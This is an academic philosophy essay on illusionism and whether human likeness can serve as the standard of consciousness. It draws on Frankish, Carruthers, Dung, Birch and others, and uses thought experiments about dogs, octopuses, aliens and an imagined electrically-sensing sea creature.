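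The philosopher Christian de Weerd defends the usual approach of starting with humans. *As Above, so Below?* (de Weerd, 2025) argues that Veit's evidence shows at most that Cambrian animals needed some way to evaluate their options, whether or not they did so consciously. Evaluation without consciousness seems possible. Birch cites a 2007 experiment in which larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones, even when the amounts appeared too briefly for them to notice.

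Researchers who start with humans can at least use people's reports to separate conscious from unconscious processing. They can then look for abilities that go with conscious perception in humans, such as learning to connect two events separated by a pause, and test other animals for them. The results may lead them to add some abilities to the list and remove others, so they don't have to treat humans as the model for every species.

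Veit replies that an evolutionary approach can use human evidence too, just as biologists who study the evolution of the eye use research on human eyes. But Veit thinks this evidence becomes less reliable for species more distantly related to us, and de Weerd concedes this. Veit leaves the question of unconscious evaluation to a reply in another journal.

Frankish objects to Veit's view for a different reason. Veit reports in his Psychology Today essay *Introspection and Consciousness* (2026) that Frankish, in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change* (2025), worries that phrases such as "commanding sensations" bring back the idea of private, felt qualities that science cannot explain. An illusionist who agrees with Frankish can still ask de Weerd's question, but only as a question about what a brain does differently when it evaluates something consciously. So far, human reports are the best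 place to look for an answer.

De Weerd therefore seems right to start from human cases, and Veit seems right to warn against stopping there. The resemblance standard prevents researchers from moving beyond those cases. Suppose researchers first think that consciousness requires a layered cortex, then find that birds, which lack one, have every related ability they can test. De Weerd's approach allows them to drop the cortex as a requirement. Under the resemblance standard, every difference from humans that affects the score still counts against birds, whatever researchers learn about them.

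### Life and "lyfe"

Biologists also have only one sample of life, because all known organisms share a common ancestor. In 2020, the astrobiologists Stuart Bartlett and Michael Wong proposed the word "lyfe" for a wider category. To count as lyfe, a system must use up free energy, promote its own growth, keep its internal conditions stable and learn from its environment. Life on Earth is one example, but a system with completely different chemistry could be another.

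Bartlett and Wong started from life on Earth because it was the only example they had. But they did not require other life to resemble it, so an alien organism without DNA or even carbon could qualify as fully as a daisy. This is a precedent for deriving a concept from one sample and then deliberately widening it.

The precedent doesn't fully support the objectors. Bartlett and Wong chose their four functions by asking what matters about earthly life, so some bias toward it may remain. They also coined a new word and kept "life" for the familiar kind. A defender of the resemblance standard could likewise keep "conscious" for humans and use another word for the aliens. That would be harmless if nobody treated the aliens' word as inferior.

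### If nothing is left over

The claim that "conscious" could track only likeness to humans depends on illusionism. A realist can say that the word was first applied to humans but tracks felt qualities wherever they occur. Illusionists deny that there are any such qualities, which seems to leave only likeness to humans for the word to track.

Even if there are no phenomenal facts, as illusionists hold, "conscious" could track many things other than likeness to humans. When biologists gave up the idea of a vital force that animates living things, they didn't conclude that "alive" could only mean "similar to humans". Illusionists can likewise still study how well a creature monitors its own states, how it uses what it learns and how much an injury disrupts its plans. Likeness to humans is only one way of summarising such facts, and it is an odd one because it requires a reference species.

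It may also remove the reason for having a standard at all. *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) presents a debate among three imaginary characters. One of them, a sceptic influenced by Dennett, expects that by the time scientists understand human minds well enough to turn to animals, they will have better categories than "conscious experience". They could then ask whether animals have versions of the mechanisms found in humans, without also asking whether the animals are conscious.

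### Carruthers and the monkey

Carruthers goes further in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019). According to a review by Jonathan Simon, he argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are phenomenally conscious, and that this makes no moral difference because consciousness is not what matters morally.

Carruthers is not a strong illusionist. He rejects private, non-physical qualities but says that phenomenal consciousness is real and consists of perceptual or emotional content that the brain broadcasts to many of its systems at once. He summarised his reasoning in two posts on The Brains Blog. The argument in *The Negative Semantic Argument* goes roughly like this:

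1. Phenomenal consciousness is all or nothing. A person may see a shape only dimly in the mist, but there is definitely something it is like to see it.
2. In adult humans, broadcast content reaches systems for reporting, for reflective thinking and for thinking about one's own mind.
3. Animals have systems that are more or less like these, and a species may be close to humans in one respect and far from them in another.
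4. Nothing in the way we apply the concept to ourselves determines how much likeness is enough.
5. So there is no fact about whether an animal's states are phenomenally conscious, and anyone who draws a line is stipulating it.

In *The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers asks what it would take for a monkey to have a state like *this*. He compares the question to the case of someone moving to a new city who exclaims, "This is the sort of neighborhood where we should live!" She may not be able to say what she likes about it. Another neighborhood is of the same sort if someone with exactly her dispositions would judge that it is after seeing it.

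By the same reasoning, a monkey has a state like mine if my dispositions to judge my own states, placed in the monkey's mind, would lead to the judgement that the same sort of state was there. But a monkey with those dispositions could reflect on its own experiences as a human does, so it would no longer have the mind I was asking about. Carruthers concludes that the question of whether the monkey has such a state has no answer, and he says the same about human infants. He thinks there is nothing more to know once we know how a monkey's mind resembles ours and how it differs.

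Carruthers therefore agrees that our concept comes from our own case and that no further facts remain, but he does not infer the resemblance standard from these premises. He accepts that animals resemble us to various degrees but denies that this makes them conscious to various degrees.

Carruthers's neighbourhood argument is open to doubt. A cold thermometer slightly cools the tea it measures, but the tea still had a temperature beforehand. Similarly, having to change the monkey to consult its introspection might show only that this is a bad way to find out about its states. Carruthers could reply that tea has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, whereas a state counts as "like this" only because of how we would judge it. This repeats the earlier disagreement about length and chic. His reply works only if "this" refers to whatever triggers our judgement, not to a state that we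 could also identify in some other way.

Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, objects that the argument would also imply that there are no facts about human consciousness. Adults differ from one another in their abilities, both within and between cultures, and presumably in how their minds work. If nothing determines how much likeness is enough for a monkey, nothing determines it for another person either. Carruthers replies, in the comments on his blog post, that his test does work for normal, fairly mature humans, because their minds can already form the required judgements. This reply preserves the facts about consciousness in most adults, but it means that there are no such facts about young enough children, and apparently no definite age at which the facts begin.

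The premise that consciousness is all or nothing is also questionable. People ordinarily assume both that consciousness doesn't come in degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a being has it. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* argues that Carruthers applies a double standard by treating the first assumption as beyond challenge while being willing to give up the second. The article adds that many animals may share a core broadcasting mechanism, in which case there could be a definite fact about whether they are conscious.

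Illusionists have particularly little reason to insist that consciousness is all or nothing, since they already reject much of what people ordinarily believe about it. If they drop that assumption, they can say that a monkey is conscious to some degree. But they still have to decide how much weight to give each similarity, as they did with the dog that is afraid of thunder. Carruthers's point about stipulation applies here too, because our first-person concept of consciousness doesn't determine these weights.

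## The reply that consciousness lies in the states introspected

Illusionists can also answer the objection by denying that a being needs the illusion to be conscious, rather than by defending the human illusion as a standard for other beings. The illusion is about a person's perceptions, pains and emotions. If consciousness consists in those first-order states, a dog that is afraid of thunder can be conscious without representing its own fear, and the aliens who introspect accurately can be conscious without having the illusion. The anthropocentrism objection would then apply to a view that illusionists need not hold.

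### Frankish's first-order account

Frankish takes this position in his 2024 paper on ethics. He distinguishes illusionism from higher-order theories such as Rosenthal's, according to which a state becomes conscious when its subject represents it. Frankish holds that consciousness consists in the first-order processes that the brain monitors. In his view, the monitoring gives these processes no new quality and only disposes people to believe that the processes have one.

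Frankish says that a stimulus sets off many adjustments in the systems that control attention, expectation, motivation and emotion. This pattern of reactions embodies what the stimulus means to the animal. He suspects that information about their own reactions helped reflective, social creatures seek out some experiences and avoid others, and that their brains therefore evolved systems for modelling the patterns in a simplified form. This model gives people the impression that a smell or an injury produces a simple inner quality.

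He then considers the objection that illusionists seem to need a division of their own. They criticise realists for dividing creatures sharply into those with an inner light and those without one, but they seem to divide creatures into those that have the illusion and those that don't. Creatures with the illusion might then have a special status, since they at least seem to themselves to have a private inner world.

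Frankish answers that this treats the illusion as a substitute for phenomenal consciousness. He says the illusion is a process that leads people to believe in "a value-conferring inner glow", rather than such a glow. A creature that starts to introspect gains new reactions to its own states, including, if it has the right concepts, the belief that they have a private feel. But its pain was already a conscious experience, and the belief does not add a seeming feel to it.

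He accepts that awareness of one's own states, which he is willing to call "introspective consciousness", comes in many forms and degrees and can affect how well a creature's life goes. Someone who reflects on a pain may start to worry about her health, but she may also find comfort that a dog could not.

On this reply, the aliens with their gauges have conscious experiences, because they see things and their wounds disturb their plans. They can also rank above humans, since Frankish expects some forms of consciousness to be much richer than ours, which the resemblance standard makes impossible. But the aliens count as conscious for the same reason that a dog does, and their detailed self-model only enriches the consciousness they already have. The reply will therefore only partly satisfy objectors who think that the self-model makes the aliens conscious.

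### Clarification or change?

In his 2016 paper on illusionism, Frankish describes a "representational zombie", a creature that has phenomenal properties but never represents them to itself. It could not think about them, remember them or respond to them emotionally. He concludes that its experiences would not be like anything, in the functional sense of that phrase.

In his reply to commentators, Frankish goes further and says, "very sketchily", that a system is a conscious subject if it represents its own mental activity through introspection in the right way and adjusts what it does accordingly. He was discussing patients in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Each half shows the ordinary signs of consciousness. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga had argued that if illusionism is true, each half must therefore be able to introspect and have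 the illusion, and Frankish agreed. On his 2024 account, however, a half that saw and felt pain would be conscious even if it never introspected.

But the 2016 paper also says that illusionists can accept a form of consciousness that consists in having states with quasi-phenomenal properties. This already locates consciousness in the states that people introspect, so the 2024 paper mostly clarifies the earlier view of which states are conscious.

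Frankish seems to have changed his view of what it takes for there to be something it is like to be a creature. In 2016, he required the creature to represent its own experiences. In 2024, he says that we can learn what it is "like" to be another creature by tracing what it is sensitive to and how it reacts, and he does not ask whether it represents those reactions. A dog without introspection would have experiences on both accounts, but there would be something it is like to have them only on the later one.

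Frankish does not mention this change. He does say that he now presents illusionism differently, but he is referring to how he describes phenomenal properties. He used to emphasise that they would be anomalous, and now emphasises that only their subject could know them.

### Dung's footnote

Dung had already argued in 2022 that an animal can have quasi-phenomenal properties without introspecting. In a footnote, he considers a sceptic who agrees that researchers should look for these properties but insists that they require introspection, so only quite sophisticated animals can have them. The sceptic's view would make illusionism closely resemble Rosenthal's higher-order-thought theory, except that the higher-order thoughts would always be wrong.

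Dung replies that certain emotional, motivational and perceptual states might be enough. An animal would need the types of states that introspecting beings misrepresent as phenomenal, but would not need to misrepresent them itself.

He is less clear about this elsewhere. When he lists what could make experiences valuable if illusionism is true, he includes introspective mechanisms along with sensory states and the reactions to them. But he says only that some subset of these matters, so he could still hold that the mechanisms don't.

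If introspection is unnecessary, consciousness could be very widespread. Dung points out that some emotional reactions are ancient, so an illusionist who identifies consciousness with a broad collection of such features might conclude that almost every animal is conscious to some degree. He adds that this would not follow if a single core mechanism produced most of the features, since many animals might lack that mechanism.

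Dung's footnote means the animal does not have to introspect, but it still uses introspection to define the states the animal must have.

### Whose introspection?

Frankish defines a quasi-phenomenal property as one that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal, and he likewise does not specify whose introspection. He compares the case with colour. After scientists discovered that colours depend on the mind, they could redefine colours as the properties that cause *our* colour sensations. But many flowers have ultraviolet patterns that bees can see and people cannot. If colours are whatever causes human colour sensations, those patterns have no colour, even if they matter to bees.

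To see how this affects consciousness, imagine a creature that drifts through the dark ocean of a distant moon. It has no use for colour vision, but it senses electrical fields. It regrows any piece it loses, so it never evolved anything like pain. When its field locks together with a stranger's, it stops feeding, sorts through its memories and exchanges some of them. For days afterwards it reacts differently to currents, food and companions, depending on what it received. Humans have nothing like this state, which we can call "meshing".

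If Frankish's definition refers to human introspection, meshing is not a conscious state, because people have never meshed and so human introspection has never misrepresented meshing as anything. The creature fails to meet the definition because its reactions to the world are unlike ours, not because of anything in its self-model.

This is still a large improvement on the resemblance standard. The frightened dog, the newborn with the pricked heel and the woman who trains herself to introspect as a neuralist all have states of the kinds that humans misrepresent, and the octopus that grooms its wound may have some too. Only creatures with unfamiliar reactions do badly, because whether they count as conscious still depends on their likeness to humans. Dung suggests asking which other beings have the type of experience that actually characterises human life. The sea creature does not have it,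 but that hardly settles whether it is conscious.

It would also be strange for another animal's consciousness to depend on human introspection. People cannot introspect how their livers regulate their blood sugar. Suppose evolution had connected human introspection to this process, and people had come to believe it had an indescribable feel. Dogs regulate their blood sugar too, so by this standard they would have had an extra conscious state, even though nothing about dogs would have been different.

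Dung's footnote suggests an answer, because it refers to states that introspecting beings *actually* misrepresent. We could draw up a list of states using human introspection as it actually is, and keep the same list even if human introspection had been different. This removes the odd result about dogs. But the list would include pain and colour vision and leave out meshing only because humans drew it up.

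An illusionist could describe the items on the list more broadly, as complex reactions to something in the world that affect what a creature does later. Pain, colour vision and meshing all fit this description. But so does the human immune system's response to a virus, which mobilises cells throughout the body and can leave a record that lasts for decades. People do not introspect this response, and few would call it conscious. Pain fits both the broad description and the narrow one, so we cannot use the human illusion to decide how broad the description should be.

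Perhaps each creature's own introspection should determine which of its states are conscious. Meshing would then be conscious if the sea creature misrepresented it as having a private feel. But creatures without introspection would have no conscious states, and neither would the aliens, whose gauges do not mislead them. This brings back the requirement that Frankish and Dung wanted to remove.

The definition could instead refer to any possible introspection, but then almost any mental state would count as conscious. Kammerer and Frankish's phenomenalist represents every state it introspects as a simple quality, and such a system could in principle monitor almost any mental state. Suppose that in a masking experiment, a woman's brain registers a shape that she sincerely denies seeing. A possible introspective system would represent this state as having a feel, so by this definition she saw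 the shape consciously. The concept of consciousness could then no longer help explain why people can report what they normally see but not shapes like this one, which Dung wants it to do.

Counting only actual introspective systems would avoid this result. But the sea creature's consciousness would then depend on whether some other species, perhaps in another galaxy, happens to mesh with it and be mistaken about it.

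### Adding an introspective system

An illusionist might compromise by saying that a state is conscious if a suitable introspective system *would* misrepresent it as phenomenal, even if the creature has no such system. Frankish reports a similar idea from the philosopher Derk Pereboom. "Phenomenal redness" could mean the neural property that normally causes people to represent a reddish feel, or the more general property of being a neural state that *could* cause this representation. A state in another species might have the more general property even if it was physically unlike anything in a human brain.

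Which systems are suitable then matters a great deal. If only humanlike ones are, an engineer who wants to install one in the sea creature must decide how to connect it, because human introspection has no input for meshing. If she leaves meshing unconnected, the system will not misrepresent it. If she connects it where pain would normally go, the creature might come to believe that meshing has an awful feel. With other wiring, it might believe that meshing has a reddish feel, so the result depends more on the engineer than on meshing. If instead every system that can produce the illusion is suitable, she can install the phenomenalist's system and connect it to whatever she likes, and almost any state qualifies again.

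Carruthers's argument about the monkey in *The Positive Semantic Argument* raises another difficulty, because giving a creature the ability to introspect changes the mind in question. An illusionist might suggest installing a device that only reads the monkey's states and changes nothing else, but by Kammerer and Frankish's definition, a system introspects only if it can use the results to control its behaviour, so such a device would not give the monkey introspection. The illusionist can still ask how a real introspective device would represent the monkey's states at the moment it was switched on, before it had changed anything. This seems a fair answer to Carruthers, but it doesn't help us choose the device.

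The least arbitrary choice is a system that would be useful to the creature. If Frankish is right, humans evolved introspection because simplified information about their reactions helped them. A similar system might help the sea creature decide which strangers to approach. It would presumably monitor meshing, which affects so much of what the creature does, and ignore countless minor processes. This gives a sensible list of states, but a useful system need not produce an illusion, as the aliens' gauges show. And meshing is on the list because it matters to the creature, so we can make the same list without imagining any device.

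### What a stimulus means to the creature

Illusionists can best answer the objection by defining conscious states without mentioning the illusion. Frankish's 2024 paper contains the ideas needed for such a definition, although he does not present them as a solution to the problem of whose introspection counts. He says that every organism has a subjective perspective, because evolution and experience have tuned its senses to features of the world that matter to its well-being. It responds to those features with a large set of bodily, psychological and behavioural reactions. Different species notice different things and react differently to the same thing. We can then say that a state is conscious insofar as it belongs to a pattern of reactions that embodies what something means to the creature.

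On this view, researchers can study consciousness even in very unfamiliar creatures. According to PRISM, Frankish thinks we can learn what it is like to be a bat by finding out which textures it can tell apart by sonar, which cues capture its attention, how these guide its flight and feeding, and how learning changes all of this. None of this research requires the bat to introspect. Researchers could study meshing in the same way.

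The table compares this definition with the other rules. It shows whether each one would count a particular state as conscious.

| State | The creature has an illusion like ours about it | Human introspection misrepresents states of this kind | Some possible introspection would misrepresent it | It embodies what something means to the creature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear in a dog that cannot introspect | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
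| Pain in an alien that reads it like a gauge | Barely, if at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meshing in the sea creature | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A person's perception of a shape she denies seeing | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

The unclear case is a serious gap in the definition. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers warns against identifying consciousness with a certain kind of perceptual content wherever it occurs, because that kind of content also occurs in standard examples of unconscious perception. One example is binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture but the person sees only one at a time. Another is the visual processing that guides movement.

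Reactions, like content, can be unconscious. In the 2007 experiment, sums of money that people failed to notice still affected their motivation, so the sums apparently meant something to them. In humans, we can separate conscious from unconscious reactions by asking people what they noticed, but we cannot do this with a creature that does not introspect.

Frankish could answer that conscious perception sets off much wider and more varied changes, and that the difference is one of degree. This is plausible for humans, but a bacterium that swims towards sugar also reacts to something that matters to it. Frankish accepts that there is no sharp line, and says that the simplest forms are ones "to which we would hesitate to apply the label 'consciousness'". Our hesitation might depend on how unlike us a creature is, so human bias could return here. His proposal to give each creature a place in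 a space of consciousness profiles would avoid drawing a line, but somebody would still have to decide which reactions the profiles should include.

Dung suggests making such decisions openly. If illusionism shows that our concept of consciousness does not pick out a single property, we can revise the concept to make it more useful in science and ethics. This is reasonable, but the sea creature's status would then depend partly on human purposes. And if we choose to call certain states conscious because they matter morally, we can't then explain why they matter by saying they are conscious.

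Anyone who equates consciousness with patterns of reaction must also explain why those patterns deserve the name. Strawson complains that Dennett's use of the word excludes what it actually means. Frankish replies, as with the punched nose, by pointing to agreed examples, such as the pain of an injured, whimpering dog.

But nobody can point to meshing in their own case, or recognise it in another creature as easily as they recognise a dog's pain. To call meshing conscious, an illusionist has to claim that pain and colour vision are conscious because of their role in a creature's dealings with what matters to it, and not because of something narrower that the familiar examples also share. Illusionism rules out phenomenal properties as the narrower feature, but not a particular brain mechanism, such as the one that broadcasts information to many systems at once. An illusionist who identifies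 consciousness with that mechanism can accept everything Frankish says about the illusion and still deny that the sea creature is conscious.

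## Proposals for a standard that is not centred on humans

Illusionism leaves it open whether the sea creature is conscious when it meshes. Anyone who gives up the resemblance standard therefore has to put something in its place, and the replacement should do three things:

- **Leave room above humans.** Humans may turn out to score highest, but the standard must not guarantee it.
- **Leave something out.** If a teaspoon counts as conscious, we learn nothing from hearing that an octopus does too.
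- **Tell us something.** The standard should help us say how one creature's mind differs from another's.

The resemblance standard's only failure is that it leaves no room for anything to rank above humans. It excludes teaspoons, and it gives definite, if odd, results about dogs and octopuses. Replacing humans with another species would not fix it, because no species should rank highest by definition. A standard that measured likeness to octopuses would leave plenty of room above humans, but it would overrate squid and underrate the aliens with their gauges as much as before.

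### Counting useful self-representation

An objector impressed by the aliens might keep the self-model and drop the comparison with humans. Under this standard, which borrows Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection, a being would be conscious to the extent that it represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control its behaviour. The aliens could then be more conscious than humans, because they could track more of their states than we do, and more accurately. Kammerer and Frankish do not propose this as a standard of consciousness, and Frankish would reject it, since he thinks a creature can be conscious without introspecting.

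Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that the definition is too general to mark out a subject. Stoljar invents "bistrospection", any process by which a system represents local restaurants in a form it can use to control its behaviour. Someone who looks up nearby restaurants on a phone is bistrospecting. So are aliens who land in front of an Indian restaurant and take it for a rival group's fuel store, because the thing they represent is in fact a restaurant. There are plenty of cases of bistrospection, but studying a hundred of them would teach a researcher nothing about the next one. Stoljar thinks the same is true of "introspection" on the liberal definition.

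The parody leaves out the fact that when a system represents its own state in order to control itself, its response changes that state, whereas a restaurant stays much the same when somebody looks it up. Engineers know that such loops share problems, whatever they are made of. For example, a system that receives information about its own state too late will overcorrect. So systems that represent themselves in this way may form a real subject of study after all. But a car's cruise control is also a loop of this kind, so this answer to Stoljar makes it harder to exclude any system.

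Stoljar suggests defining introspection more narrowly, as a *distinctive* process that represents a system's own *conscious* states. A process is distinctive if it differs from the perception and inference that the system uses to learn about other minds. This definition excludes the scientist with the brain scans without relying on the limits of present technology. Kammerer and Frankish do rely on those limits, which Stoljar finds baffling in a project about all possible minds.

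The narrower definition cannot be a standard of consciousness, because we would have to know which states are conscious before we could apply it. If we kept only the requirement that the process be distinctive, two of the aliens would stop introspecting when they connected themselves to each other's gauges, because each would then read the other's mind exactly as it reads its own. Yet neither would have lost any self-knowledge.

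Computers are the obvious difficulty. Any machine that can read its own registers and memory stores arguably represents its own processing, and if that were enough for consciousness, most computers would already be conscious. Schwitzgebel, in a 2026 overview of AI consciousness, calls this the Problem of Minimal Instantiation and raises it mainly against higher-order theories. A theorist who doesn't want to accept that most computers are conscious can say that the machine has the wrong kind of self-representation, represents the wrong kind of thing, or lacks something further that consciousness requires.

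Kammerer and Frankish's wording suggests that a laptop tracking its free memory isn't introspecting, because the amount of free memory is not a mental state. But they are also willing to study states that merely function like mental ones, and what a laptop holds in memory does affect what it does next. A criterion is still needed for which functions make a state mental enough, and the definition of introspection doesn't provide one.

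Ranking systems higher for having richer self-models makes the problem worse. The software that runs a data centre may track the temperature, workload and free memory of thousands of machines and move jobs between them accordingly. No human tracks their own moods so closely. If the ranking depends on how many states a system represents and how accurately, the data centre ranks above the people who work in it.

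### Giving each creature a profile

Frankish would give up the single ranking. In the project he describes, researchers could expose a creature to a standard range of stimuli, record its pattern of reactions to each, and combine the records into an overall profile. Each profile would have a position in what he calls "consciousness space". Researchers would ask where a creature is in this space instead of whether it is conscious.

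Some realists have already begun work of this sort. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, start from the scale that doctors use for patients with disorders of consciousness, which runs from coma to full wakefulness. Critics object that it hides important differences between patients. Birch and colleagues expect the differences between species to be greater still, and they think the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". They propose five dimensions:

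| Dimension | What varies | One way to study it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail the animal consciously perceives with a given sense | Find the smallest differences it can learn to respond to |
| Evaluative richness | How finely it weighs good against bad | Offer it a sweeter drink in a colder room |
| Unity | How far its experiences at one time belong to a single perspective | Train it using one eye and test it using the other |
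| Temporality | How far its experience forms a continuous stream and reaches into the past and future | See whether it plans for needs it does not yet have |
| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | Put a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror |

Some of the experiments have had surprising results. Rats put up with more cold for a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh taste and temperature on a common scale, but hermit crabs have given similar results in comparable experiments. When a pigeon learns something through the part of one eye's view that guides pecking, it can use what it learned when seeing with the other eye, but it almost never can if it learned through the rest of that eye's view. In a disputed 2019 study, cleaner wrasse, which are small reef fish, scraped their throats after seeing a coloured mark there in a mirror. They scraped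 much less when the mark was transparent or there was no mirror.

Humans do not rank highest on every dimension of consciousness. Birch and colleagues assess perceptual richness separately for each sense, and they think elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than we do, but less detailed visual ones.

The human case still influences how they describe some dimensions. They take healthy adult humans as their example of highly unified experience. Much of an octopus's nervous system works with some independence from the rest, and they ask whether an octopus might have two conscious perspectives, or even nine. If it has nine, it scores low for unity, but it would score high if researchers called the same dimension "multiplicity". The choice of name does no harm as long as nobody treats a high score as better than a low one.

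The framework also takes for granted that the animal is conscious. A security camera picks up fine visual detail, but Birch and colleagues do not want to credit it with rich experiences, so they look for separate evidence that an animal perceives something consciously. One sign is that the animal can learn to connect a sound with a puff of air that arrives a second later. Humans seem to learn this only if they are aware of both, so the test that excludes cameras is based on evidence from humans.

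Frankish can't exclude the camera in the same way. Realists treat a profile as a guide to an experience that the researcher cannot observe. Frankish holds that the profile maps the experience itself, so there is no further question of whether anything is felt. His space can exclude things only by placing them far away. He can still answer that the camera's profile is almost empty, because the camera registers a great deal but hardly reacts, and nothing it registers matters to it. A bacterium does react to things that matter to it, so it gets a place near the edge of the space.

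### How far from us?

Frankish writes that the profiles will provide an objective measure of how similar a creature's experiences are to our own. This may be the resemblance standard again, depending on how researchers use the measure.

Suppose a profile has *n* dimensions. If *xᵢ* is a creature's position on dimension *i* and *hᵢ* is the human position, one natural measure of how much the creature differs from us is the distance

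d = √[(x₁ − h₁)² + (x₂ − h₂)² + ... + (xₙ − hₙ)²]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, perceptual detail and planning, each scored out of 10, and humans score 5 on both. A creature that scores 8 on both and a creature that scores 2 on both are equally far from us (d is about 4.2). Judged by distance alone, they would be equally conscious, even though their positions show that the first surpasses us on both dimensions and the second falls short on both.

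The resemblance standard measures only how much a creature differs from humans, while Frankish also considers how it differs. He expects some forms of consciousness to be much richer than ours, which would make no sense if similarity to humans were all that counted. People may reasonably want to know how much a creature differs from them, but they also need to know in what ways.

The "standard range of stimuli" is more likely to bring in human bias. A human committee might choose lights, tones, pinpricks and sugar. The sea creature would hardly react to any of these, so its profile would suggest that it experiences very little. The committee would not have thought to include a stranger's electrical field. Researchers would have to find out how the creature lives before they could choose suitable stimuli, and a range chosen that way would no longer be standard.

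### Redefining the word for a purpose

Dung suggests that illusionism makes three other views about consciousness more attractive. Gradualism is the view that there are borderline cases between being conscious and not being conscious, as well as richer and poorer experiences. Pluralism is the view that consciousness is a mixed set of features rather than a single property. Normativism is the view that we should revise the concept of consciousness to make it more useful, especially in ethics.

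Gradualism and pluralism together tend to imply that nearly every animal is conscious to some degree. Normativism lets us resist this conclusion by dropping the features that our old concept loosely tracked but that serve no useful purpose. An animal with only those features would then no longer count as conscious. Dung therefore leaves open whether the revised concept would cover most animals or only a few.

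The concept serves at least two purposes, which may conflict. In ethics, Dung wants it to pick out the features that make experiences good or bad in themselves. In science, it helps to explain why people can report ordinary pictures but not masked ones. A person who looks at a grey wall and feels nothing about it can still report it, so her experience counts for the scientific purpose but may not count for the ethical one. We might do better with two words, since anyone who kept a single word would have to decide which purpose takes priority when they conflict.

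A concept designed for human purposes need not be centred on humans, because it can apply to other creatures on the basis of facts about them. People needed the word "poison" because they did not want to be poisoned. Yet chocolate can poison a dog in an amount that would not hurt a person, and a vet who says so is describing what chocolate does to dogs, not how closely dogs resemble people.

Which creatures qualify depends on how we describe the scientific purpose. If it is to explain verbal reports, creatures that cannot talk are largely irrelevant. But an octopus or the aliens could qualify if the purpose is to explain why some of what a creature perceives can guide almost anything it does, while the rest produces only fixed reactions. Dung's proposal is better thought of as a method for producing a standard than as a standard. It can allow for creatures that rank above humans and can exclude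 some things, but we can't use it to judge any particular creature until somebody has chosen the purposes.

### Building up from simple systems

Open Philanthropy's notes on its 2017 conversation with Frankish describe two ways to find which features of a mind we care about. We can start with a mind like a human's and imagine removing features until it no longer seems to matter morally, or start with a very simple system that doesn't seem to matter and imagine adding features until it does. Frankish thought that both might be useful, but that adding features seemed likely to be more general and less anthropocentric. He was discussing moral status, but the same methods could help us decide what to call conscious.

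However many features we remove from a human mind, we never arrive at meshing. Tomasik imagines taking a mind apart piece by piece while keeping its ability to reflect on itself. What remains is a few lines of computer code that print a question about whether it feels like something to see red, and then print "true" or "false" after a trivial check. Tomasik responds that consciousness comes in degrees, which depend on the complexity of both the self-reflection and the mind it reflects on. This is sensible, but every mind in the series is still a simplified human mind.

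Someone who starts with simple cases and builds up can add a sense of electrical fields as easily as a sense of sight. Veit (2023) supports starting with unfamiliar cases by citing Lyon's (2006) remark that the thing researchers want to explain is often not the best place to begin. Even people who mainly want to understand human consciousness may therefore learn more by starting with something simpler.

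But the builder has to know when to stop. As a possible stopping point, Frankish suggested to Muehlhauser that a system matters morally only if it has preferences about its own internal states. A dog that wants its pain to stop has such a preference. A chess computer can be said to prefer winning, but that preference is about the game on the board, not the computer's internal states.

This condition doesn't mention humans, but it is easy to meet if "preference" is read loosely. A laptop that closes programs when its memory fills up acts to change its own internal state. If the chess computer counts as preferring to win, the laptop seems to count as preferring to have free memory. Frankish presumably means something more demanding, and he would have to say what it is without describing a human preference.

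Human intuition also affects when a system starts to seem conscious. Muehlhauser had suggested writing simple example programs to test people's intuitions. Frankish expected that people would pay little attention to the details of how such programs worked and much more to what they did, and he mentioned the inner monologue as a feature that might seem relevant. Someone who started with a simple program might therefore add a dozen kinds of self-control without feeling that anything had changed, then become convinced that it was conscious as soon as it began to produce an inner monologue. The builder would still be judging the program by a human trait, even after starting with something simple.

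### How consciousness can spread to everything

All four proposals have trouble excluding very simple systems. A standard based on human likeness, whatever its faults, easily excluded them, and Tomasik shows how many systems can count as conscious without it.

Suppose consciousness requires a thought about another mental state. Normally, we would say that a person's visual system identifies a cloud, and she has a second-order thought when she notices that she sees it. Tomasik points out that the boundary between a person and her surroundings is not sharp. She breathes in moisture from the air, and light from the cloud sets off activity in her brain. If we treat the cloud as part of her "extended mind", its movement across the sky is the first-order process and her visual system's response to it is second-order. Early vision would then be conscious, though most scientists think it isn't. With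 enough freedom in drawing the boundary, we could treat any event as a higher-order thought about whatever caused it.

His other example is a bacterium that swims towards a chemical. A higher-order theorist would say that it isn't conscious because it has no complex representation of itself. Tomasik replies that the bacterium is itself an extremely detailed model of the bacterium, and that the world contains it. He borrows this idea from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who found that simple robots do better by using the world as its own model than by building an internal one. If the world is a kind of mind, the bacterium is one of its thoughts, and a paramecium that hunts and eats the bacterium is using that representation.

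Tomasik knows that calling a bacterium a model of itself is strained, and we can reject the claim without mentioning humans. Something is a representation only if it can be wrong. A map can put a bridge in the wrong place, but a city can't be a mistaken map of itself, and a bacterium can't be a mistaken model of itself. A cloud fails this test too, because it doesn't represent anything and so can't misrepresent anything.

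This excludes clouds, but it may not exclude real bacteria. *E. coli* finds food by comparing the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds ago, which it records in chemical changes to its receptors. That record can be out of date, and it controls how the bacterium swims. The bacterium arguably represents something, and it certainly has a stake in the result. To exclude it, we have to require something more, such as greater complexity, greater flexibility or a larger range of reactions, and specify how much.

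In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argues that any version of functionalism that avoids liberalism (attributing minds to things that lack them) falls into chauvinism (denying minds to things that have them).

One of his examples shows why. It uses a very small theory of pain, in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functionalist who relies on this theory defines pain as whatever state plays that role. But it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states connected in the right way. The machine would fit the definition without being in pain. The functionalist can exclude it by adding more detail to the theory, but that detail will come from the creatures psychologists know best, so the theory will eventually exclude Martians who suffer but whose minds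 work differently.

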